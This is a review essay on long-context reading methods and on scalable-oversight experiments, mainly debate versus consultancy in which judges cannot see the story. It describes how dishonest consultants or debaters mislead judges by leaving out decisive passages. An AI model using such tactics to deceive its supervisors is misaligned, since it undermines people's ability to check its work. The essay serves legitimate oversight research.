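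The paper claims that a weaker model working in chunks can beat a stronger one that reads everything. On the number task, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.55 with chunks, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with the whole list. This result could be useful to someone choosing a cheap system. However, it compares different models, and finding numbers in a list is close to the ideal task for splitting into chunks.

### Counting and the OOLONG benchmark

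*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from such tasks. In its synthetic half, the input is a list of short items such as text messages, film reviews or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to work out which category is most common, whether one user sent more spam than another, or how the mix of categories changed after a certain date. The input doesn't give the items' categories, so the model has to classify nearly every item and then add up the results.

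GPT-5 scored 85.6 out of 100 on 8,000-token inputs and 46.4 on 128,000-token inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 74.4 to 48.0. When the researchers put the correct label next to each item, scores rose by only 1 to 11 points. The models could therefore classify single items well enough, but had trouble finding the right ones and keeping count.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. A numerical answer that is off by *k* earns 0.75 to the power of *k*. If the correct count is 20, a model that is 10% too high is off by 2 and earns 0.56. In a text 16 times as long, the count might be 320, and the same 10% error earns almost nothing. OOLONG scores therefore fall as the text gets longer, even if the model's relative error stays the same. A method that labels items one by one and adds them up in code avoids this problem.

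Some models also reached their output limit before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below random guessing at 256,000 tokens, largely because its reasoning exceeded that limit and it returned no answer. Researchers comparing whole and divided reading should count these runs separately, as they would runs that hit a harness's cap.

The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell, and their records serve as the answer key. The questions are again mostly about counts, such as how many spells the characters cast in an episode, but the text is harder to divide. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later, or decide afterwards that it never happened. Two workers could each count the same spell. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single episodes of about 55,000 tokens and 36.5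 on three episodes together. Bertsch and colleagues didn't test a divided method on either half.

### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) did test one on the synthetic half. It introduced the RLM harness, in which a model works on the text through Python code. The main model at first sees only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. Anything its code prints comes back shortened, so the model can't print the whole text into its own context. The code can call another model inside a loop, so it can easily go through thousands of lines and store the answers in a list. At recursion depth 0, the main model can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the models it calls have their own harnesses.

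The table shows scores and average cost per question for two tasks that fit into GPT-5's 272,000-token context window. OOLONG-Pairs is a harder version of OOLONG in which the model must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

| Method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole text | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| GPT-5 with the text in its window, code and calls to a model | 40.0 | $0.85 | 28.4 | $1.11 |
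| RLM, depth 0 | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On OOLONG, code alone did worse than reading the whole text, but adding calls to other models raised its score from 36 to 56. This is the clearest sign in these results that delegation itself helped. A program can't easily tell from keywords whether a question is about a person or a place. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone provided more than half the gain. The answer there can be a very long list, which a program can assemble from a variable but a model would have to write out.

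The OOLONG result comes from only 50 questions, so the margin of error on the 12-point lead is up to about 20 points either way, though it would be smaller if the two methods mostly failed on the same questions. The harness also cost three times as much on average as reading the whole text. A few very long runs raised that average, and across the study the median run was cheaper than the median whole reading. The harness used GPT-5 as the main model but gave the delegated work to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so the comparison isn't strictly between two uses of one model. The gain would probably have been larger with GPT-5 throughout.

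With Qwen3-Coder as both the main model and the helper, the score on OOLONG rose from 36 to 48 at depth 1, but fell to 26 at depth 2 and 32 at depth 3. This model often made coding errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with the depth-1 harness on three synthetic tasks at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, and the harness did consistently better beyond about 16,000. Sandlund's model with 8,000-token workers also beat whole-text reading on OOLONG at 40,000 tokens, though only the divided version had extra training. The average QuALITY story is about a third as long as the 16,000-token crossing point, so division seems unlikely to raise accuracy there.

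The harness had larger leads on two other tests. It scored 91.3 on questions about a collection of 6 to 11 million tokens, where GPT-5 alone scored 0, and 62 on questions about computer code, where GPT-5 alone scored 24. But the collection and some of the code repositories were far too long for GPT-5's context window. These results show that the harness can handle texts too long for a model to read, which is a different advantage from reading a novel better.

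### Following a chain of facts with PARSER

Workers can count independently, but some questions require one worker's finding to change what another looks for. To work out which of two films had the director who died first, workers have to identify the directors before they can look for when each one died. Li and colleagues built PARSER for questions like this. A lead model, which sees the question but never the text, sends a query to readers that each have one chunk of up to 4,096 tokens. Readers that find nothing relevant don't reply. The lead model uses the findings to write the next query, for up to 12 rounds.

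The researchers trained the lead model on questions from HotpotQA and left the readers untrained. The table shows results from a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the lead model hadn't trained on. The readers were always the 4B model, and the models that read the whole text could reason before answering.

| Length in tokens | Qwen3.5-4B, whole | PARSER, 4B lead | Qwen3.5-9B, whole | PARSER, 9B lead | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole |
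|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 88.3% | 87.0% | 88.3% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| 28,000 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| 56,000 | 83.6% | 87.8% | 85.2% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| 112,000 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 89.1% | 87.2% | 92.2% |
| 224,000 | 70.3% | 85.9% | 82.8% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| 448,000 | 63.3% | 88.3% | 57.8% | 88.5% | 82.8% |
| 896,000 | 39.1% | 87.0% | 52.3% | 88.0% | 80.5% |

PARSER's accuracy hardly changes with length. The curves for PARSER and whole-text reading meet at about 28,000 tokens with the 4B model, and seem to cross for good between 112,000 and 224,000 with the 9B model. The 9B curves also switch order at 56,000 tokens, but a four-point difference means little with so few questions. PARSER with the 9B lead also overtakes DeepSeek-V4-Pro between 112,000 and 224,000 tokens. This isn't a true crossing point, because the comparison doesn't include DeepSeek-V4-Pro with decomposition.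 A stronger model could score higher both as the lead and when reading the whole text.

The trained lead model might also explain part of PARSER's advantage over whole-text reading. To test this, the researchers kept the 4B lead model but replaced the chunk readers with one reader that got the entire text. On HotpotQA, this version stayed within two points of PARSER up to 56,000 tokens, but was 11 points behind at 112,000 and 32 points behind at 896,000. This is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that shorter inputs help in themselves, though the lead model had learned to work with chunk readers and may have worked better with them for that reason.

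Which method is faster also depends on the length of the text. At 7,000 tokens, PARSER took 5.3 seconds per question, while the 4B model took 1.2 seconds to read the whole text and answer without reasoning. PARSER became faster somewhere between 224,000 and 448,000 tokens, and at 896,000 tokens it took 78 seconds, compared with 185 for the 4B model. PARSER used a second, smaller graphics processor for the lead model.

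Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the order in which facts appear, comparing PARSER with two systems that read a text once from start to finish and keep a running record, much like Sandlund's sequence of workers. When the fact needed for a later step of the reasoning came first in the text, both systems lost a lot of accuracy because they had dropped it before its relevance was clear. PARSER was barely affected, since it could go back and query again. Mystery novels deliberately put clues before their explanations, so a single pass with a running record seems a poor choice for them.

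Still, PARSER's texts were collections of separate paragraphs. Each step had an answer that one reader could recognise, such as a name or a date, and the question suggested what to ask first.

### When the whole novel beat retrieval

*SagaScale* has 1,124 questions about 103 real novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens. The paper excludes every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. It compares whole-text reading with two kinds of retrieval, using the same model for each. The simple kind searches once and returns three 512-token passages. In the other, the model can search up to eight times and change its query after each result.

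The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions whose books fit in its context window, so scores can be compared within a row but not between models with different windows. The last column shows how often a whole-text run gave an answer in a format the software couldn't read.

| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 0.3% |
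| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 53.8% | 63.1% | 53.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% | 31.1% |

Whole-text reading beat repeated search in 8 of the 14 model settings, including by 19 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 with GPT-4.1. Some of its losses seem to come more from badly formatted answers than from poor reading. With the whole text, o1 answered 51.7% of the questions correctly even though nearly a third of its answers were unreadable. About 75% of its readable answers were correct, which is better than its score with repeated search. That 75% may slightly overstate how well o1 reads whole texts, because the unreadable answers may have come from longer books or harder questions.

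Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also stayed about the same for books of up to a million tokens. Its overall lead was so large that this kind of search seems unlikely to match it at any length in the dataset. The other models with million-token windows became less accurate as the books got longer.

However, the opposing method was weak. Eight searches return at most 12,288 tokens, about 5% of an average English novel in the set. A decomposition in which workers read every chapter would miss much less. The answers are short facts, such as how many children Dr. Holmes has in *Mrs. Dalloway*, and chunk readers like PARSER's might find many of them. The result is therefore evidence against searching a novel for a few passages, but it provides little evidence about reading the whole novel in parts.

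### Motive, irony and plot

These studies seem to disagree mostly because they used different kinds of questions. In counting tasks, missing links between parts of the text cause almost no errors, because a worker can classify a headline without seeing the others. Dividing the text therefore works better once length causes more errors in whole-text reading than the workers make, which happened at only about 16,000 tokens with GPT-5. Questions about chains of facts do depend on links between parts, but a lead model can restore them by asking follow-up questions. Division also did better on these questions, at lengths between about 28,000 and 224,000 tokens, depending on the model.

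Interpretive questions are different because a worker may not recognise the evidence. OpenAI's researchers, for example, expected chapter summaries to miss small hints of resentment. Another round of queries would help only if the lead model had already identified resentment as a possibility. Irony is harder still, because knowing the narrator can reverse a passage's apparent meaning. A worker could quote the suspicious remark in its report, but it has little reason to choose that remark over hundreds of others.

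None of the studies shows decomposition beating whole-text reading on interpretive questions about novels. The open questions and summaries from ∞Bench come closest, but the summary scores measure word overlap, and one of the two gains on the open questions depends on a single chunk size. The hidden-speaker task, which relies most on how people treat one another, showed no gain. These results don't show that decomposition would lose, because no study compared how one model answers questions about motive or irony from whole novels and from full sets of chapter reports.

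A large gain on OOLONG shows that a model loses track of many small items in a long input, and that separate calls and a program can count them more accurately. But a method could get a perfect score without ever connecting two passages whose meanings depend on each other, so the gain doesn't show that decomposition can handle such passages. It also gives no reason to think that a supervisor could trust the combined answer to a question about a character, where there are no labels to add up.

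NoCha would be a reasonable dataset for the missing test. Its books range from 49,000 to 336,000 tokens, and about 480 of its 1,001 pairs need the whole book if its annotators' sample is typical. Splitting those pairs into three groups by book length would put about 160 in each. If the whole and divided readings differ on 30% of the pairs, each group could be large enough to detect a difference of about 12 points, before any correction for pairs that share a book. The test could then detect a gap as large as those PARSER showed at 224,000 tokens with the 4B model, but not the small differences near a crossing point.

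## What experiments find when the judge cannot read the story

In the experiments described so far, the model answering the question could not read the whole story. In other experiments, models that have read the whole story help a judge who cannot read it, either a person or a weaker model, choose an answer. This is closer to supervising capable AI, because a supervisor often depends for information on the system it is checking.

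It also makes improvements harder to interpret. A judge who hasn't read the story learns something about it from almost any kind of help, and so may choose better answers without getting better at telling a sound argument from a misleading one.

### Supervisors with five minutes to read

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study supervision with existing models. The approach, now called sandwiching, needs a task that experts can do and ordinary participants can't, and a model whose ability lies between the two. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. When they think they have succeeded, the experts check the results. If the results are poor, the researchers try another method of supervision.

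In Cotra's example, a language model has absorbed a lot of medical research and many discredited claims. The test is whether people with no medical training can get only good medical advice from it, without asking a doctor or reading the literature.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with questions from QuALITY. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the answer key replaced the experts. Reading one of the stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. In that time they could scroll through the full story and chat with an Anthropic assistant that had the story in its context window. The software didn't pass the question to the assistant, so participants had to decide what to ask. When time ran out, the software submitted whatever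 answer they had selected.

| Who answered | Accuracy, four options |
|---|---|
| Participants alone, five minutes | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 76.8% |
| Participants with the assistant, weighted vote | 86.0% |
| Readers with unlimited time, majority of three | 93.5% |

Participants with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant's best score and 28 points higher than participants alone. Their most reliable method was to ask for a quotation that contained the answer and then find it in the story. When the assistant only paraphrased, they searched the story for a distinctive term it had used, such as "radium gun". The assistant was less helpful with questions of interpretation, where it more often invented details.

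The results come from only four people, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question. A real supervisor wouldn't have that feedback, although accuracy hardly improved with practice.

Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant who got 89% right without the assistant, apparently because this person could read a whole story in five minutes. The exclusion is reasonable, because someone who doesn't need the assistant can't stand in for a supervisor who does. But it also shows that the other participants were non-experts only because of the time limit, since they could have read the story too with another 25 minutes.

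The unaided score may also be too low, which would make any kind of help look better. QuALITY's hurried checkers did almost as well in 45 seconds (48.2%) as these participants did in five minutes, though the two groups answered different questions. Bowman and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and some may not have made full use of their time.

### Two debaters or one consultant

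The assistant in that experiment was unreliable but trying to help. Debate is a method for getting the truth from models that may not be trying to help. In the version Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so if refuting a lie is easier than making one convincing, training models to win debates should teach them to tell the truth.

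Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from which side the consultant takes. The judge also has no opponent to point out what the consultant leaves out.

In the story experiments, the debaters or consultant can read the story, but the judge can't. Each question has two answer options, one correct and one wrong but tempting. Since about 2023, the experiments have usually included verified quotations, which the software marks as matching the story word for word. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

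### Results with hidden stories

The earliest results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew the text write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments didn't make judges more accurate. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

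Bowman and colleagues describe their five-minute limit as similar to the arrangement in these studies. If so, the judges could briefly search the text themselves, so the debaters' arguments could add less.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges and recruited stronger debaters, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, each debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotations. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could quote at most 500 characters, or 1.8% of the story, per round. A consultant got twice the space, to keep the total equal.

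The judge decided when to stop. Judges stated a probability for each answer, and their score was

Score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

This scoring rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from continuing until they have seen most of the story. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges would have scored better by saying 50% immediately, because some of them became confident in wrong answers and the extra rounds lowered their scores.

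In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model call picked the most persuasive one. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. Both people and models judged the debates.

| Judge and experts | Without help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
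|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Model judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The model judge scores 48% with no text, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the whole text, so debate recovers 62% of the gap between no text and the whole text. Consultancy recovers only about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues report that debate recovers about 60%.

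The human recovery rates are less certain because neither study tested people who had the story. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debate between people recovered about 80% of the gap, assuming that judges started at 50% accuracy and that people with the story would score 92.5%. The starting point is reasonable because judges' first estimates were between 45% and 55% in nine out of ten debates. The 92.5% is based on debaters' opinions about how many of the official answers were right. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the recovery rate is 97% if readers of the story would score 89%, and 70% if they would score 100%.

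Both studies are also fairly small. Michael and colleagues' 10-point difference between debate and consultancy rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). They started the consultancies several months after the debates. Khan and colleagues' human judges made 953 judgements in the final test, but on only 47 questions, so the 88% could be off by up to nine points.

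Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows, and GPT-4's weakness as a debater may explain the exception. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts did, and often repeated quotations. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

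If debate works as intended, the judge's accuracy should rise as debaters get more persuasive, because the debater with the correct answer gains more from skill. Khan and colleagues compared models and ways of selecting arguments, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

### Quotations, arguments and opponents

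A debate gives the judge quotations from the story, arguments about them, and an opponent's reply to each argument. Khan and colleagues ran debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate, by a wide margin, with only quotations, and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered the judge's accuracy because the arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead it. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find that format more natural.

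Human judges may respond differently, since people can be better at following an argument. But when Khan and colleagues read transcripts of debates that human judges got wrong, the most common cause was a weak case for the correct answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, 46% of the wrong decisions came after the debater with the correct answer failed to use important evidence when it was needed.

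Which passages the judge sees matters more than how much text is quoted. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in human consultancies, yet they were more accurate after debates. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the passage that decides the question. In 52% of the wrong decisions after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

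A judge who sees 3.5% of a story has a limit ratio of about 29, a tighter limit than most of the workers in earlier sections had. The judge can work from so little text because the debaters have read the whole story and know which passages matter, whereas nobody in a decomposed reading has read the whole story.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters by having a model debate against itself, again about stories that the judge couldn't read. It tested debate, ordinary consultancy, and double consultancy, in which the judge hears one consultant for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's arguments. Comparing debate with double consultancy makes it possible to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of hearing them respond to each other.

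| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, nearly all of this gain came from hearing both sides. On the hard ones, hearing both sides accounted for 5.3 points, and the debaters' replies to each other may have added the other 3.7. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, which also suggests that replies add little.

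If debate helps mainly by finding the right passages, an ordinary search might work as well. In tests by Laitenberger and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 81.7% on four-option questions when given up to 1,000 tokens of retrieved passages. Khan and colleagues' model judge read transcripts of up to 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens, and scored 75.6% with only two options. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o is a newer model and Khan and colleagues used only hard questions. Future experiments should still compare debate with a judge who can search the story, not just with one who knows nothing about it.

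### The same methods with nothing hidden

An information gap exists when one party has seen material that the other hasn't. An ability gap is a difference in skill or knowledge that remains when both have the same material. The hidden-story experiments create an information gap, so they can't show whether debate also helps with an ability gap.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strength judged.

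The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone, for the three tasks with a hidden article and five text-only tasks without one.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When Kenton and colleagues gave the judges the article, all four did better reading it themselves than judging a debate about it. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, only GPT-3.5 benefited from debate, and one result at *p* = 0.037 among four judges could be chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the debater, so we can learn little about weak judges from its result. Debate made no clear difference on the image questions.

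Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is an easy baseline when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen. On the tasks with a hidden article, that answer was correct for 88% of the questions, and judges were more accurate with this consultant than with a debate. Judges were still misled less often by debate when the chosen answer was wrong, which matters more if the purpose is to catch a model's mistakes.

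### Critics of code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports more encouraging results with newer models. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as an independent critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, who could see the whole problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

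The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
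| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points, mostly because the new prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic. The gain was still statistically significant.

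Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better, and the judges also checked less when there was one. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict after hearing only the proposer, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic as well, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the proposer and critic had said. The researchers inferred the rule about when critics help by comparing only five pairs, so it needs testing on other models.

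The judge had all the text, so these gains can't come from filling in missing text. For example, a critic might point out an input that makes a program fail. The judge could have found that input alone but often didn't, so the critic helped make up for a gap in ability.

It is less clear that the judges got better at judging. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so a judge that simply copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. In the transcripts, these judges do check the critics' claims, but the critics were giving their own opinions, not arguing an assigned side. A better test of the judge would include critics who sometimes defend a wrong verdict on purpose.

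Further rounds of argument also did not help the judges. Those who saw only the opening statements scored no differently from those who saw full debates, and gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the problems.

### People and models as judges of unfamiliar facts

Earlier experiments with nothing hidden used models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared model judges with human ones. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. In one part of the study, participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each of the 507 participants took part once, and the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers with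 correct and incorrect beliefs about the general topic.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved by 16 points (*p* = 0.028), while people who heard a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant.

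The human result is weaker than it looks. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) after it, which is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Since they started below 50%, even random answers after the debate would have raised their score on average. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by 8.9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

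Two other groups also read a debate on their own before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, roughly 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain of about 10 points brought accuracy clearly above guessing, so debate probably helped people on these questions, though by less than 16 points.

The contrast between people and models is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues also ran a version where the prompt told models to hold a correct or an incorrect belief about the topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, about as much as it helped people. It made little difference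 for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The human judges may have lacked relevant information even though no document was hidden from them. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, and someone who had never heard of them could learn from the debate that they existed. The debaters could therefore help by supplying facts, much as a debater helps by quoting a story. A version in which participants first read a short encyclopedia article on the topic would show how much of the gain came from supplying such facts.

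### How much of the benefit is missing text

When a model judges debates about short stories, nearly all of the benefit of debate probably comes from giving the judge text it couldn't read. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge gained 28 points from debate compared with having no help, but it did better with only the quotations, or with the whole story, than with the full debate. On tasks where the judge wasn't missing any text, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no benefit for models of about the same period.

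Debate's benefit over consultancy is different, because both give the judge text. In the human experiments with the strongest experts, judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, given the same space for arguments. An opponent makes it harder to hide or misdescribe a passage, so the judge gets better text and more reliable claims about it. This helps a supervisor who can't trust the expert, but it doesn't show that judges became better at evaluating a case when they had all the evidence.

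Elasky and colleagues have the best evidence of a benefit beyond making up for missing text, with gains of 7 to 16 points for three of their five pairs. For human judges, it is unknown how much of the gain goes beyond that. They gained 28 points in Khan and colleagues' experiment and roughly 10 in Carro and colleagues', but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless because the questions, judges and starting points all differed.

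To measure the share directly, a researcher could have the same judges answer the same kind of questions under five conditions:

| What the judge gets | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The question and options | The starting point |
| Only the debaters' quotations | Delivery of text, compared with the question alone |
| The full debate | The effect of argument, compared with the quotations alone |
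| The whole story | The effect of having all the text, compared with the question alone |
| The whole story and the debate | The effect of debate when nothing is hidden, compared with the story alone |

Khan and colleagues ran the first four of these with a model judge. The last one would be the hardest to measure on short stories, because a judge with the story is already right 92.5% of the time. If the debate corrected 6% of the judge's answers and made 3% wrong, detecting the difference would take about 780 questions, before correcting for questions that share a story. Human judges would also have to read every story, so the test might cost less with shorter texts and harder questions that readers still sometimes get wrong with the whole text in front of them.

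## Deciding whether a result carries over to tasks beyond human ability

Suppose a model limited to 1,000 tokens per call answers story questions almost as well as when it reads the whole story. Or suppose a judge who can't see the story usually picks the right answer after a debate. Researchers want to know whether the same method would help people supervise an AI system that is better at the task than they are. They can't test that yet, so they infer it in four steps:

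1. An imposed limit creates a gap between the limited worker or judge and someone who has the whole text.
2. A method such as decomposition or debate closes much of that gap.
3. The gap between people and a more capable AI system is like the imposed gap in every way that matters to the method.
4. The method would therefore close much of that gap too.

Experiments can establish the first two steps, but they don't test the third, which the conclusion mostly depends on. The third step may also be true for one method and false for another, because methods depend on different things.

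*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, describes ideal supervision as feedback as good as that of a person who understood all the AI system's reasons for its output and had an unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Hiding a story from a judge limits the judge's understanding, because the judge doesn't know what the debaters know, but it does little to test the effects of a limited ability to reflect. Story questions differ from tasks beyond human ability in at least four ways, and each affects different conclusions.

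### Answers that can be quoted

The answer to a question about a story usually depends on passages that can be quoted, so a judge who sees the right ones can often recognise the answer without reading the rest. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model judge did best when it saw only quotations.

Some difficult supervision is like this. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second system could point to a few lines with a flaw, and a person could quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

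Other reasons can't be quoted. Shah and colleagues note that an AI system may act on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on concepts it learned from experience that can't be described briefly in words. A model might predict that an alloy will crack because it resembles thousands of earlier samples in many small ways. The model could show a supervisor a few of those samples, but they wouldn't be enough to establish whether the alloy will crack.

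The story results should carry over best to long documents in which each error is in one place and easy to recognise once someone points it out. They provide much less evidence about judgements that rest on many weak signals. Interpretive questions about novels are more like those judgements, and no experiment has yet shown that decomposition works better on them than reading the whole text.

### Limited readers who reason as well as before

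A worker with an 8,000-token limit is the same model as the one that reads the whole text, so it's no worse at reasoning, though it has less to read. Likewise, a person who judges a debate about a hidden story can follow any argument that a reader of the story could follow.

Shah and colleagues consider hiding information from the judge partly an advantage, because it makes clear what the expert knows and the judge doesn't, while the judge can still reason about the arguments. Weaker judges may be unable to follow the arguments, so their verdicts can be too noisy to train a model on. The gap between a weak and a strong language model may also be unlike the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

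They caution that the future gap will probably include reasoning ability and persuasiveness as well as knowledge. Kenton and colleagues also argued that the gap in an experiment should ideally come from several abilities. The experiments mostly support this concern. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper about combining human and AI ratings, notes that debate gave judges little benefit once they had the missing information. However, Elasky and colleagues have since found gains for some pairs of models.

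A small loss of ability can matter a lot in a long argument. Suppose that an argument has 50 steps, a supervisor judges each one separately, and mistakes are independent. The chance of judging every step correctly is

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of judging all 50 correctly |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 98% | 36% |

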